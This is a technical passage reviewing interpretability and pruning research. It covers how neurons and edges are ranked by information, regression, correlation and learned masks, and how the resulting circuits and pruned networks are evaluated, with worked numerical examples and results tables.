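Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, had already tested a simpler measure on wider networks. Their networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and their CIFAR-10 networks had four hidden layers of 250 or 500. They trained 50 networks for each setting, except for CIFAR-10, where they trained 35.

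For each neuron, they calculated the mutual information between the class and whether the neuron was on or off. They did not condition on other neurons, so the computation did not grow exponentially with width. They also tried entropy, which measures only how much a neuron varies, and a score for how well a neuron distinguishes one class from the rest.

They set more and more neurons to zero in order of score and compared the damage with that from a random order. They chose this cumulative ablation because removing a single neuron from a redundant network often has a negligible effect. If the score works, removing the lowest-ranked neurons first should do less damage than random removal, and removing the highest-ranked first should do more.

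When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together by mutual information, removing the least informative neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random, and much more in networks trained with dropout. When they ranked each layer separately, mutual information generally worked as a guide to pruning in networks with ReLU neurons.

The two results are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group reverses when someone combines the groups. These numbers are invented:

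| Layer | Information about the class (bits) | Accuracy lost after ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but the two most informative neurons across both layers matter least. In the real networks, first-layer neurons detected general features that individually carried little information about the class, but the second layer depended on them. Second-layer neurons were more informative and more redundant. Pruning both layers by a single ranking of informativeness therefore removed almost all of the first layer before any of the second.

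Anyone who prunes by information should therefore compare neurons within a layer. The ratio that Venkatesh and colleagues used may reduce this problem, because doubling both flows in a layer leaves the ratio unchanged. They calculated the correlations between flow and effect separately for each layer, which avoids the problem.

These results also suggest that width alone does not make information useless as a guide to pruning, since the layers were 17 to 83 times as wide as those in the MNIST networks of Venkatesh and colleagues. But part of the success was easy to achieve, because only about 70 of the 250 neurons in the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing the others had almost no effect. A neuron that is always off has no information and no effect, so any score that detects inactivity would have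 found the same split.

Redundancy made the ranking less useful in the fourth hidden layer. About 100 of its 500 neurons were enough for full performance, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones to destroy performance. Mutual information gives two identical neurons the same high score, although the network needs only one. Conditioning on other neurons, as information flow does, helps in the exclusive-or example but would not solve this problem.

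The results also depended on how the networks were built and trained. Information and damage were only very weakly related in networks with sigmoid neurons, whose activations range smoothly from 0 to 1. The results were inconclusive with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Amjad and colleagues suggest that batch normalization combined with dropout may make deep layers more redundant, so the choice of which neurons to remove matters less.

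A score that works for choosing groups of neurons can still fail to identify the most important neuron. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five language models copy a domain name or IP address from a prompt. They ranked individual dimensions of selected attention heads' outputs by information and by the effect of ablation. The two rankings put the same dimension first in only one model. In three others, the top dimensions were different but belonged to the same head, and in the fifth they belonged to different heads. The rankings may disagree partly because the information score concerned whether the prompt was a retrieval task or simple arithmetic, while the ablation score concerned the probability of the right answer.

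## Regression and correlation methods on larger networks

The Gaussian information estimate requires only covariances, but the number of subsets to search still grows exponentially with a layer's width. Regression avoids this search by fitting one equation that includes all the earlier components. Yin and colleagues use regression in CircuitLasso, which finds circuits from recorded activations without patching or gradients.

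### CircuitLasso

The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on M prompts and record the activations at L locations, such as the output of every attention and MLP layer. Each location has d activations. Average each one over the prompt's tokens.
2. Put the locations in the order in which the model computes them.
3. Use Lasso regression to predict each activation from all the activations at earlier locations.
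4. Keep every nonzero coefficient as an edge from the earlier component to the later one.

If H contains the recorded activations and A the coefficients, the regression minimises:

‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the Lasso penalty on the coefficients' absolute values, and λ sets its strength. Suppose three earlier components are uncorrelated and have coefficients of 0.80, −0.30 and 0.05 in an ordinary regression. If the penalty shrinks each one toward zero by 0.10, stopping at zero, they become 0.70, −0.20 and 0, so the third component gets no edge.

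If two earlier neurons always have identical activations, the penalty is the same whichever one the regression uses. CircuitLasso may therefore keep either neuron or both, much as ACDC's choice between redundant heads depends on the order of its tests. CircuitLasso also finds only linear relationships, so it would miss the exclusive-or. Averaging over tokens also removes information about which token an attention head copied from.

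### When regression is cheaper than gradients

Location number ℓ has d activations to predict from (ℓ − 1)d earlier ones, which requires (ℓ − 1)d² coefficients. Adding these up over all the locations gives L(L − 1)d²/2. The fitting algorithm uses every coefficient for every prompt at each step, and it takes roughly 1/√ε steps to come within ε of the best solution. The total cost is therefore about:

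M L(L − 1)d² / (2√ε)

For GPT-2 small, with 24 locations of 768 activations each, the regression has about 163 million coefficients, more than the model has parameters.

CircuitLasso and EAP-IG both need one forward pass per prompt to record activations. Yin and colleagues estimate that EAP-IG then needs another forward pass and a backward pass. For prompts that are short relative to d, they find that CircuitLasso is cheaper when the number of tokens n satisfies:

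n > L(L − 1) / (24S(2 + f)√ε)

S is the number of transformer blocks, and f is the MLP size divided by the hidden dimension. The hidden dimension cancels out because the compute for both methods grows as d², but the number of locations does not. With two locations per block, f = 4 and ε = 0.0001, CircuitLasso takes less compute for prompts longer than 32 tokens in GPT-2 small and longer than 221 tokens in a model with 80 blocks. Recording each head's output separately, which makes 156 locations in total, would raise the threshold for GPT-2 small to about 1,400 tokens.

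When prompts are much longer than the network's width d, the compute EAP-IG needs grows only in proportion to d, so the number of tokens at which regression starts to need less compute than EAP-IG grows as √d.

These thresholds are rough because the formulas leave out constants. They are probably also too high, since the estimate includes only one set of gradients, as in plain EAP. EAP-IG with five steps would need about five times as much additional computation, which would lower the thresholds for short prompts by the same factor.

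Regression takes much more computation with learned features. Replacing 768 activations with 32,768 features at both locations multiplies the computation needed to connect them by about 1,800. Yin and colleagues limited this computation by connecting only consecutive layers, which leaves out direct edges between more distant layers.

### Accuracy and speed

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers with known circuits. Yin and colleagues used 16 of its synthetic cases and the two-name task. They counted each missing or extra edge as one error:

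| Method | Mean errors per circuit | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso with non-linear regression | 2.84 | about 60 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-IG and almost as accurate, but neither was very accurate. The 16 synthetic circuits have an average of only 3.3 edges, so a method that returned no edges would make an average of 3.3 errors. CircuitLasso averaged 2.3 errors and EAP-IG averaged 2.2. CircuitLasso found an average of 40% of the true edges in each circuit, compared with 49% for EAP-IG. In four circuits, CircuitLasso found none of the true edges.

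The largest model tested with CircuitLasso was Gemma-2-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters, but the task was only to select features at a single layer. The researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies, using data in which profession and gender were strongly related. They then inspected the features with the largest coefficients and set those related to gender to zero. This took 107 seconds, excluding the inspection, compared with 908 seconds for SHIFT, a method that selects features using interventions. Accuracy on balanced data was 81.5% with CircuitLasso and 77.1% with SHIFT. Retraining the classifier raised these to 96.9% and 96.0%.

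The speedup rose from 7x on Pythia-70m to 8.5x on Gemma-2-9B. But a single-layer regression has one coefficient per feature, while a circuit needs one for each pair of features in different layers, so these timings don't show how long it would take to find a circuit in Gemma.

### Spurious edges

Yin and colleagues also traced circuits between learned features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 example sentences from linguistics publications. They worked backwards from the final-layer features that best predicted whether a sentence was grammatical. This starting point was weak, because the classifier was right on only 72.8% of test sentences, compared with 69.1% for a classifier with almost all its coefficients close to zero.

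One edge led from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often appeared in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry."

Regression can't rule out such links when a common cause is missing from the data. Suppose an unrecorded component C affects an earlier component X and a later component Y. C has a variance of 1, Y equals C, and X equals C plus unrelated noise with a variance of 1. The coefficient for predicting Y from X is:

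cov(X, Y) / var(X) = 1/2

Ablating X would not change Y, so the true effect is zero. More prompts would only make the estimate of ½ more precise. If the regression included C, the coefficient for X would fall to zero, but it is hard to record every common cause in a transformer. The residual stream carries information from layers that the regression leaves out, and sparse autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly. Knowing the order of the layers prevents edges from pointing backwards, but doesn't rule out unrecorded common causes.

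Yin and colleagues judged the link between the hunger feature and the "-self" feature from the features' meanings. Ablating the hunger feature and measuring the "-self" feature would test the link directly. They ablated features in GPT-2 itself, and their circuits were about as faithful as SHIFT's. However, they ablated edges only in the regression model, by setting coefficients to zero. This can't expose a spurious edge, because removing its coefficient changes the regression's prediction even if the network doesn't use that connection.

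### Information flow routes

CircuitLasso needs many prompts to estimate its coefficients, whereas *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) scores the edges behind one prediction with a single forward pass and no corrupted prompt. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum, and the method scores each part by how close it is to the total. It does not measure mutual information, despite its name.

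If y = z₁ + … + z_m, the scores are:

proximity(zⱼ) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ) = proximity(zⱼ) / sum of all the proximities

The notation ‖y‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values in y. For example, suppose y is (4, −2), so ‖y‖₁ is 6:

| Part | Value | Distance from y | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | (3, −1) | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| z₂ | (1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| z₃ | (0, −2) | 4 | 2 | 33% |

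The search starts from the final vector at the token where the model makes its prediction. It keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the vectors they come from, and repeats until it reaches the input.

A part's share of the vector can differ greatly from its effect on the output. In the example, suppose a later component adds the two coordinates and gets 4 − 2 = 2. Without z₂, the vector would be (3, −3) and the sum would be 0, so the result depends entirely on z₂, even though z₂ has an importance of zero. The method also treats attention weights as constants, so it doesn't trace what determined where a head attends.

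Ferrando and Voita report that the method took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the two-name task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. That is about 100 times as fast, although they took ACDC's time from Conmy and colleagues' paper rather than running both methods on the same machine. This speed let them analyze Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences. In that model, the heads that mattered most for addition were among the lowest-scoring on ordinary text.

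In GPT-2 small, most of the heads that Ferrando and Voita found for the two-name task belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. Information flow routes also included several heads outside that circuit that were active on every prompt. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita compared the results with those for prompts containing three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses both information flow routes and path patching on multilingual models, also reports that information flow routes tend to produce larger circuits with more general-purpose components. Isolating the components for a specific task may therefore still require a contrasting prompt.

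On the task where the model completes a range of years, different heads stood out when the contrasting prompt's starting year ended in 00 instead of 01. Ferrando and Voita see this as evidence that patching is fragile. But their comparison depends on the contrast in the same way, and researchers choose a contrast to specify which part of a behaviour they want to explain.

### Pruning with noise

Correlations can also help researchers choose which connections to remove. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) test a rule called noise-prune, which adds random noise to every neuron's activation and measures how the activations vary together. If two neurons fluctuate together, they probably share inputs or influence each other through other paths, so a positive connection between them may be redundant.

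For a connection of weight w between neurons i and j, the probability of keeping it is:

- K × w × var(xᵢ − xⱼ), if w is positive
- K × |w| × var(xᵢ + xⱼ), if w is negative

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two neurons' activations, and K sets how many connections remain. Probabilities above 1 count as 1. The rule divides each surviving weight by its probability of being kept, so each weight's average over many random prunings equals its original value.

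Suppose that K is 1, w is 0.5, and both activations have a variance of 1. If their covariance is 0.8, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, and the connection has a 0.2 probability of surviving. If it survives, its weight becomes 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the activations are uncorrelated, the connection always survives and its weight stays at 0.5.

Senthil and Chaudhuri trained 24 networks of 512 neurons on eight tasks that involved memory, timing and comparing stimuli. Each network had 261,632 recurrent connections. They pruned each network once, without retraining. This table gives the percentage of above-chance accuracy that remained:

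| Method | 50% removed | 60% removed | 70% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-prune | 93.6 | 81.0 | 56.0 | 31.4 |
| Noise-prune, with a limit on strengthening | 95.7 | 87.5 | 65.1 | 35.7 |
| Noise-based scores, lowest removed, no strengthening | 86.2 | 53.8 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
| Smallest weights removed, no strengthening | 72.1 | 35.3 | 9.9 | −1.5 |
| Random sampling by weight size, with strengthening | 92.5 | 79.6 | 54.5 | 31.2 |

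The last row shows that most of noise-prune's advantage over removing the smallest weights came from random sampling and strengthening, rather than from the correlations. The correlations helped more when the researchers capped strengthened weights at 3.7 times their original values. Without that cap, the rule multiplied a few weights by hundreds, which could make the network unstable.

Noise-prune adds noise to the network to measure the correlations, so it is not purely observational. The pruned networks retained an average of 86% of the unpruned networks' accuracy, but 76% when the correlations came from task activity alone. Removing the task input and keeping the noise made almost no difference.

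The theory behind the rule suggests that larger networks should be able to lose a greater share of their connections. For certain linear and rectified-linear networks, the number of connections needed to preserve the network's dynamics grows as N log N, where N is the number of neurons, while the total number grows as N². Doubling N from 512 to 1,024 would therefore reduce the share needed by about 44%. This result doesn't cover the non-linear networks in the experiment. Senthil and Chaudhuri also tested 24 networks of 1,024 neurons, but they mainly report that the best limit on strengthening hardly changed.

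### Preserving correlations between output units

Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Structure Function Search*, remove whole neurons or filters. Their method, ASF-S, borrows the idea of functional connectivity from neuroscience, where it means that activity in different brain regions is correlated. It works as follows:

1. For each class, measure how similarly each pair of output units responds across images, using cosine similarity. Do this separately for images the network classifies correctly and incorrectly.
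2. Reduce each table of similarities to one number per output unit, which describes the unit's position in the main pattern.
3. Subtract the numbers for incorrect images from those for correct ones, and find the main directions in which these differences vary across classes.
4. Score each hidden unit by how strongly its weights align with those directions, after multiplying them by the average weights of the output layer.
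5. Remove units that score below a threshold, which can differ between layers, and retrain only the output layer.

The correlations therefore come only from the output layer, and the method scores hidden units by their weights rather than their activity. The formula for step 4 also doesn't specify how to match a unit's incoming weights to the entries of a direction. In the MNIST network, a unit in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights, while each direction has 10 entries, one for each output unit.

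The MNIST network had 267,000 parameters, and the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 had 183,000 and 815,000. Illeperuma and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and included the larger VGG-16 network there. This table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 70% of the parameters:

| Network | Data | ASF-S | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
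| Fully connected | MNIST | 0 | – |
| Two convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Six convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Two convolutional layers | CIFAR-100 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| Six convolutional layers | CIFAR-100 | 18.6 | 38.0 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 20.5 | 47.3 |

ASF-S recovered the original accuracy in two of six cases, and the largest convolutional network lost the most accuracy. Some comparisons with other methods are uneven. In the two-layer network on CIFAR-100, ASF-S reduced the computation for each image by 33%, while the other methods reduced it by 88%. The methods removed the same share of parameters but from different places, which may account for some of the difference in accuracy. On VGG-16, the methods reduced computation by similar amounts, so ASF-S's smaller loss of accuracy there is better evidence for the method.

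Illeperuma and colleagues also pruned MLP neurons in three blocks of BERT-base, a 12-block language model. At 60% to 70% sparsity, ASF-S recovered more accuracy than random pruning but was only competitive with choosing neurons by the size of their weights, which was also a strong baseline against noise-prune.

### Assumptions and checks

The four methods rest on different assumptions, and the researchers tested them in different ways:

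| Method | Main assumption | Check against interventions |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | Links are roughly linear, and the data include the important common causes | Ablated features in the model, but edges only in the regression |
| Information flow routes | A part's share of a vector reflects its importance to the output | Compared heads with circuits that others found by patching |
| Noise-prune | Neurons that fluctuate together have other paths between them | Removed many connections together, without retraining |
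| ASF-S | Similarities between output units identify the useful hidden units | Removed many units together, then retrained the output layer |

The pruning experiments test whether a network still works without a whole set of parts, so they don't show that each part's score is accurate. For CircuitLasso and information flow routes, researchers could patch a random sample of the edges each method kept and another of the edges it rejected. The method would be wrong about any kept edge that has no effect and any rejected edge that has a large one.

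## Deciding what to prune and how much

The methods in the earlier sections all rank nodes or edges. To turn a ranking into a circuit or a smaller network, researchers also have to decide how many nodes or edges to keep. That number depends mainly on how uneven their effects are.

### Equal and unequal effects

Suppose a network has 10,000 edges whose effects are all positive and add up exactly, and a researcher wants the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect. If the effects are equal, that set contains 9,000 edges.

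Now suppose the second-largest effect is half the largest, the third is a third of it, and so on, so that effects fall as 1/rank. The k largest effects then add up to about:

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k ≈ ln k + 0.577

If effects fall as 1/rank, with the largest equal to 1, the effects of all 10,000 edges sum to 9.79, and 90% of that is 8.81. The k largest effects sum to about ln k + 0.577, so reaching 8.81 takes about 3,800 edges. If effects fall as 1/rank² instead, the total is 1.645, and the six largest effects add up to 1.491, or 91% of it.

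| How effects fall | 90% of the total, 10,000 edges | 99% of the total, 10,000 edges | 90% of the total, 1,000,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9,000 | 9,900 | 900,000 |
| 1/rank | about 3,800 | about 9,070 | about 237,000 |
| 1/rank² | 6 | 60 | 6 |

In the middle row, the larger network needs 24% of its edges and the smaller one 38%, but the larger network needs 63 times as many edges. So the share can fall while the number rises, even if the effects follow the same rule in both networks. The table also shows that a circuit's size means little unless its faithfulness is known. When effects fall as 1/rank², raising faithfulness from 90% to 99% takes ten times as many edges.

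Real effects can also be negative. If three edges contribute +6, +3 and −4 to a logit difference, the full network's logit difference is 5, but keeping only the two positive edges gives 9. Researchers who want to reproduce the model's behaviour should therefore rank edges by the absolute size of their effects.

### Small effects that add up

Suppose removing any one edge changes a logit difference by at most 0.0001. Removing 1,000 such edges can lower it by up to 0.1, and removing 80,000 can lower it by up to 8, more than twice the difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. If the effects are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and removing 80,000 typically changes the difference by about 0.03. A researcher who has tested the edges only one at a time doesn't know which case applies.

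The same threshold can also discard a larger share of the total effect in a larger network. If the largest effect is 1 and the others fall as 1/rank, a threshold of 0.001 keeps the top 1,000 edges, however many edges the network has. The discarded edges account for 8% of the total effect in a network of 2,000 edges, 24% in one of 10,000 and 48% in one of a million.

KL divergence can hide this kind of accumulation. It is at its minimum for the intact model, so when the change in the logits is small, it grows with the square of that change. Suppose removing each of 500 edges alone gives a divergence of 0.000001. If the edges affect the logits in unrelated ways, removing them all gives about 500 times as much, or 0.0005. If they all push the logits in the same direction, the change is 500 times as large and the divergence is 500² times as large, or 0.25.

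ACDC can distinguish these two cases because it leaves earlier removals in place, whereas testing each edge separately in the intact network can't. When the edges all push in the same direction, the kth removal adds k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1 millionths to the divergence. With a threshold of 0.0001, ACDC would remove the first 50 edges it tests and keep the 51st, because removing that one would add 0.000101.

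### How many edges the Pythia circuits kept

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide a direct comparison across model sizes, since they used ACDC to find circuits for the same copying task in all five Pythia models. For each model, they looked for thresholds where no other threshold gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence, then chose one of these. This table shows the circuits they used to make that choice, with shares converted to numbers of edges:

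| Model | Edges in the graph | Share kept | Edges kept | Threshold | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 32.9% | 436 | 0.00158 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,399 | 0.00063 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,465 | 0.00025 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.4% | 941 | 0.00158 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,095 | 0.00063 | 0.50 |

From Pythia-70m to Pythia-410m, the share of edges kept fell to about an eighth of its value, while the total number of edges rose eightfold. Pythia-70m is a poor baseline because it copied the right word only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on how common the words were. Pythia-160m and Pythia-1.4b both did the task well, and their circuits have the same threshold. Pythia-1.4b has seven times as many edges in its graph as Pythia-160m, and 1.5 times as many in its circuit.

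The table doesn't show whether a larger hidden dimension makes circuits smaller. Pythia-1.4b has the same graph as Pythia-410m and twice the hidden dimension, and it kept 40% fewer edges. But its threshold was also 2.5 times as high, and its circuit diverged more from the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried thresholds spaced by a factor of 2.5, and moving from one to the next changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. At Pythia-410m's threshold, Pythia-1.4b might therefore have kept 4,200 to 6,300 edges, more than Pythia-410m did.

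Under these thresholds, removing roughly 77,000 edges from Pythia-410m could have raised the divergence to about 19, but it reached only 0.29. A threshold for each edge therefore limits the total damage only very loosely, and the limit gets looser as the graph grows.

Circuit size also depends on the prompts, even when the task is the same. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for copying the rarer words kept 3.2% of the edges, while those for copying the most common words kept 2.5%, a difference of about 560 edges.

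### Sparse neurons, dense connections

Whether effects look sparse depends on which units are treated as nodes. Suppose a behaviour depends on one direction in a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each number is a node. If the direction lines up with a single number, one node accounts for the whole effect. If it is spread evenly over all the numbers, about 3,700 nodes are needed to account for 90% of the effect, even though the network computes the same thing in both cases.

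Arora and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B when they looked for the parts that make verbs agree with their subjects. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations, then combines them into an output vector that it adds to the residual stream. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers in the output vector. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a meaning that the numbers in the output vector don't have.

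The roughly 200 neurons that reproduced the behaviour are less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. Circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders were about as small, so learning a separate dictionary of features had little advantage on this task. This is a strong example of sparse effects in a fairly large model, but the sentences followed four simple templates.

A behaviour can depend on very few neurons and still need a large share of the edges between them. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, scored the edges between them and removed the weakest. Faithfulness of just over 80% required about 100,000 edges, or roughly 100 per neuron. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but 1,000 neurons form fewer than 500,000 pairs, so the share is probably closer to 20%.

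Some single neurons also had large effects. Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of one neuron that responds to mentions of state capitals while the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of the questions, this could change the model's answer from the capital to the state.

### Removing neurons or removing weights

Pruning nodes requires fewer decisions than pruning edges, because removing a node removes all its edges. Pythia-410m has 408 attention heads and MLP blocks but 80,581 edges. Node pruning also gave a better tradeoff between bias and accuracy than edge pruning in the networks trained on census data. But node pruning can't keep a node's useful connections while deleting its harmful ones.

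Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026), in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, prove that this restriction can make pruning much less effective. They start with a random, untrained network with one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons and no biases, and try to make it imitate a single target neuron by pruning it without changing the remaining weights. The pruned network succeeds if its output is within ε of the target's for every input up to a certain size.

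With d inputs, the number of hidden neurons in the starting network must satisfy:

- Pruning whole neurons: N must be at least about d/ε
- Pruning single weights: N of about d × log(d/ε) is enough

Suppose d is 100 and the allowed error is reduced from 0.1 to 0.001. The minimum width for neuron pruning rises 100-fold, while the width sufficient for weight pruning rises by only about two-thirds.

Weight pruning is more efficient because it can approximate each of the target's weights with a sum of some of the available random weights. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, so at least one subset's sum is likely to be very close to the target weight. Each additional number doubles the number of subsets, so the number of random weights needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

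Neuron pruning keeps or removes all of a neuron's weights together. The output of a ReLU neuron bends where its input crosses zero. To approximate the target, the pruned network must keep a neuron whose bend is within about ε of the target's, and the bends of any other neurons it keeps must cancel out. A random neuron's bend is that close with probability about ε, so the unpruned network needs about 1/ε neurons to contain one that qualifies.

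The bound for neuron pruning holds until N is exponentially large in d, and it assumes that every hidden neuron has an output weight of 1. With random output weights, Ferré and colleagues prove a weaker bound that still grows as 1/ε. They also point out that errors compound across layers, so a deeper target network requires a smaller ε in each layer, which makes the gap more important.

The theorem doesn't show that neuron pruning works badly in trained networks, where training can align neurons with useful computations. It also concerns whether a good pruned network exists, not whether an algorithm can find it. The theorem assumes no retraining after pruning, which fits the search for circuits better than it fits compression, where engineers usually retrain. Engineers also have a practical reason to remove whole neurons, since the smaller weight matrices that result run faster on ordinary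 hardware, while removing scattered weights usually doesn't speed up the network.

### Learned masks

A ranking gives each edge a fixed score, but an edge's importance can depend on which others remain. Learned masks address this by choosing the edges jointly. In Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, each edge has a mask z between 0 and 1, and the later node receives this signal through the edge:

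z × clean output + (1 − z) × corrupted output

A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 replaces its signal with the corrupted one. The search works as follows:

1. Freeze the model's weights and give every edge a mask.
2. Run the model with the masks and measure the KL divergence from its normal predictions.
3. Add a penalty for having more edges than the target, and use gradient descent to adjust all the masks together.
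4. Raise the target sparsity gradually during training.
5. At the end, round every mask to 0 or 1.

Rounding could do a lot of damage if many masks ended near 0.5. To discourage such values, the method adds random noise to each mask during training, stretches the result from [0, 1] to [−0.1, 1.1], and clips it back to [0, 1]. A value of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1, while 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0. Most masks can therefore settle at exactly 0 or 1.

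In the earlier example of two redundant heads, testing each head separately would discard both. With masks, the penalty can lower both values without harming the output until the heads' combined signal falls to 1. Lowering them further harms the output, so the best solution after rounding keeps one head. As with ACDC, the choice of head is arbitrary.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on the two-name task in GPT-2 small, with 96.6% of the edges removed:

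| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | Not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning took nearly the same time on the larger dataset because it used a fixed number of training steps. It could match the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit with fewer than 40% as many edges. The methods were closer on two simpler tasks, with a single template or only two likely answers. The comparison includes plain EAP but not the better gradient methods that followed, so it doesn't show how learned masks compare with those.

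It was difficult to remove enough edges using edge masks alone. Bhaskar and colleagues solved this by adding a mask for each node and multiplying it by the masks on the node's outgoing edges, so the search could discard many edges at once. The method has to store every component's output separately, because each later component may receive a different mixture of them. Running it on CodeLlama-13B required 32 H100 GPUs.

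In that model, they looked for circuits that evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and False", either with written instructions or with three worked examples in the prompt:

| Prompt | Edges kept, of 3,872,820 | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,041 | 82.0% | 79.3% | 90.0% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 89.3% | 87.3% | 91.3% |

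Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the edges. The first is about as large as the GPT-2 small circuits in the previous table, which have about 1,100 edges, although CodeLlama-13B has 119 times as many edges in total as GPT-2 small. A circuit therefore doesn't have to grow with the model. But the task has only two possible answers, and the circuits disagreed with the full model on about one question in ten. Their accuracy was within three points of the model's partly because they correctly answered some questions the model got wrong.

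### Masks on nodes

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* applies learned masks to nodes of several sizes at once, from whole attention and MLP blocks down to single neurons. If the search removes a block, it also removes everything inside it. This table compares the results with Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small:

| Task | Heads removed, edge masks | Heads removed, node masks | MLP blocks removed, node masks | KL divergence, edge masks | KL divergence, node masks |
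|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 43% | 76% | 50% | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Gendered pronouns | 72% | 78% | 75% | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Range of years | 75% | 94% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Edge Pruning kept every MLP block, but it removes edges and isn't designed to eliminate whole nodes, so this comparison favours node masks. The smaller node circuits were also much less faithful, by KL divergence, on two of the three tasks. On the third, the range of years, node masks removed many more parts with almost no loss of faithfulness.

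Node masks took 350 seconds and about 6 GB of memory, while Edge Pruning took 2,756 seconds and 33 GB. The Edge Pruning time is identical to the one Bhaskar and colleagues had reported, so the two methods may not have run on the same machine. The memory difference is more informative, since node masks don't require separate copies of every component's output. The lower memory use let the researchers prune Llama 3.1 8B on one 40 GB GPU.

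They interpret their results on two Llama models as evidence that larger models are more redundant. For the two-name task, the share of heads removed rose from 88.7% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 91.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one. But the remaining circuit grew from about 58 heads to 92, and from 12 MLP blocks to 23. As in the Pythia models, the circuit in the larger model had more components but made up a smaller share of the whole.

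A node circuit doesn't show which of its nodes exchange information. Pruning edges after nodes can help. On the two-name task, however, it removed only about 3.7 percentage points more of the edges, because pruning the nodes had already removed most of them.

### Networks trained with few weights

These methods all look for a sparse circuit in a network that wasn't trained to have one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The models started dense and became sparser during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero by the end.

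The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks, each a simple choice such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They used learned masks to find the smallest set of nodes that reached a fixed loss on each task, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Each node was very small, such as one neuron or one number that an attention head receives from the residual stream. Each edge was a single nonzero weight.

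The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on text from the training data. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues changed the size of their models in two ways:

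- Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller, but the model became worse at predicting code.
- Increasing the hidden dimension while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and the model better.

The second result differs from the pattern in Pythia, where larger graphs usually had circuits with more edges. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same while the number of neurons doubles, each neuron has half as many connections on average. The model can then use separate neurons for separate concepts instead of packing several into one. In an ordinary model, a larger hidden dimension adds connections along with neurons. More training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

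Weight sparsity also keeps small effects from adding up, at least across missing connections, because connections with zero weight contribute nothing, however many there are. One of the researchers explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that this approach guarantees sparse interactions, without the many small interfering weights of a dense model.

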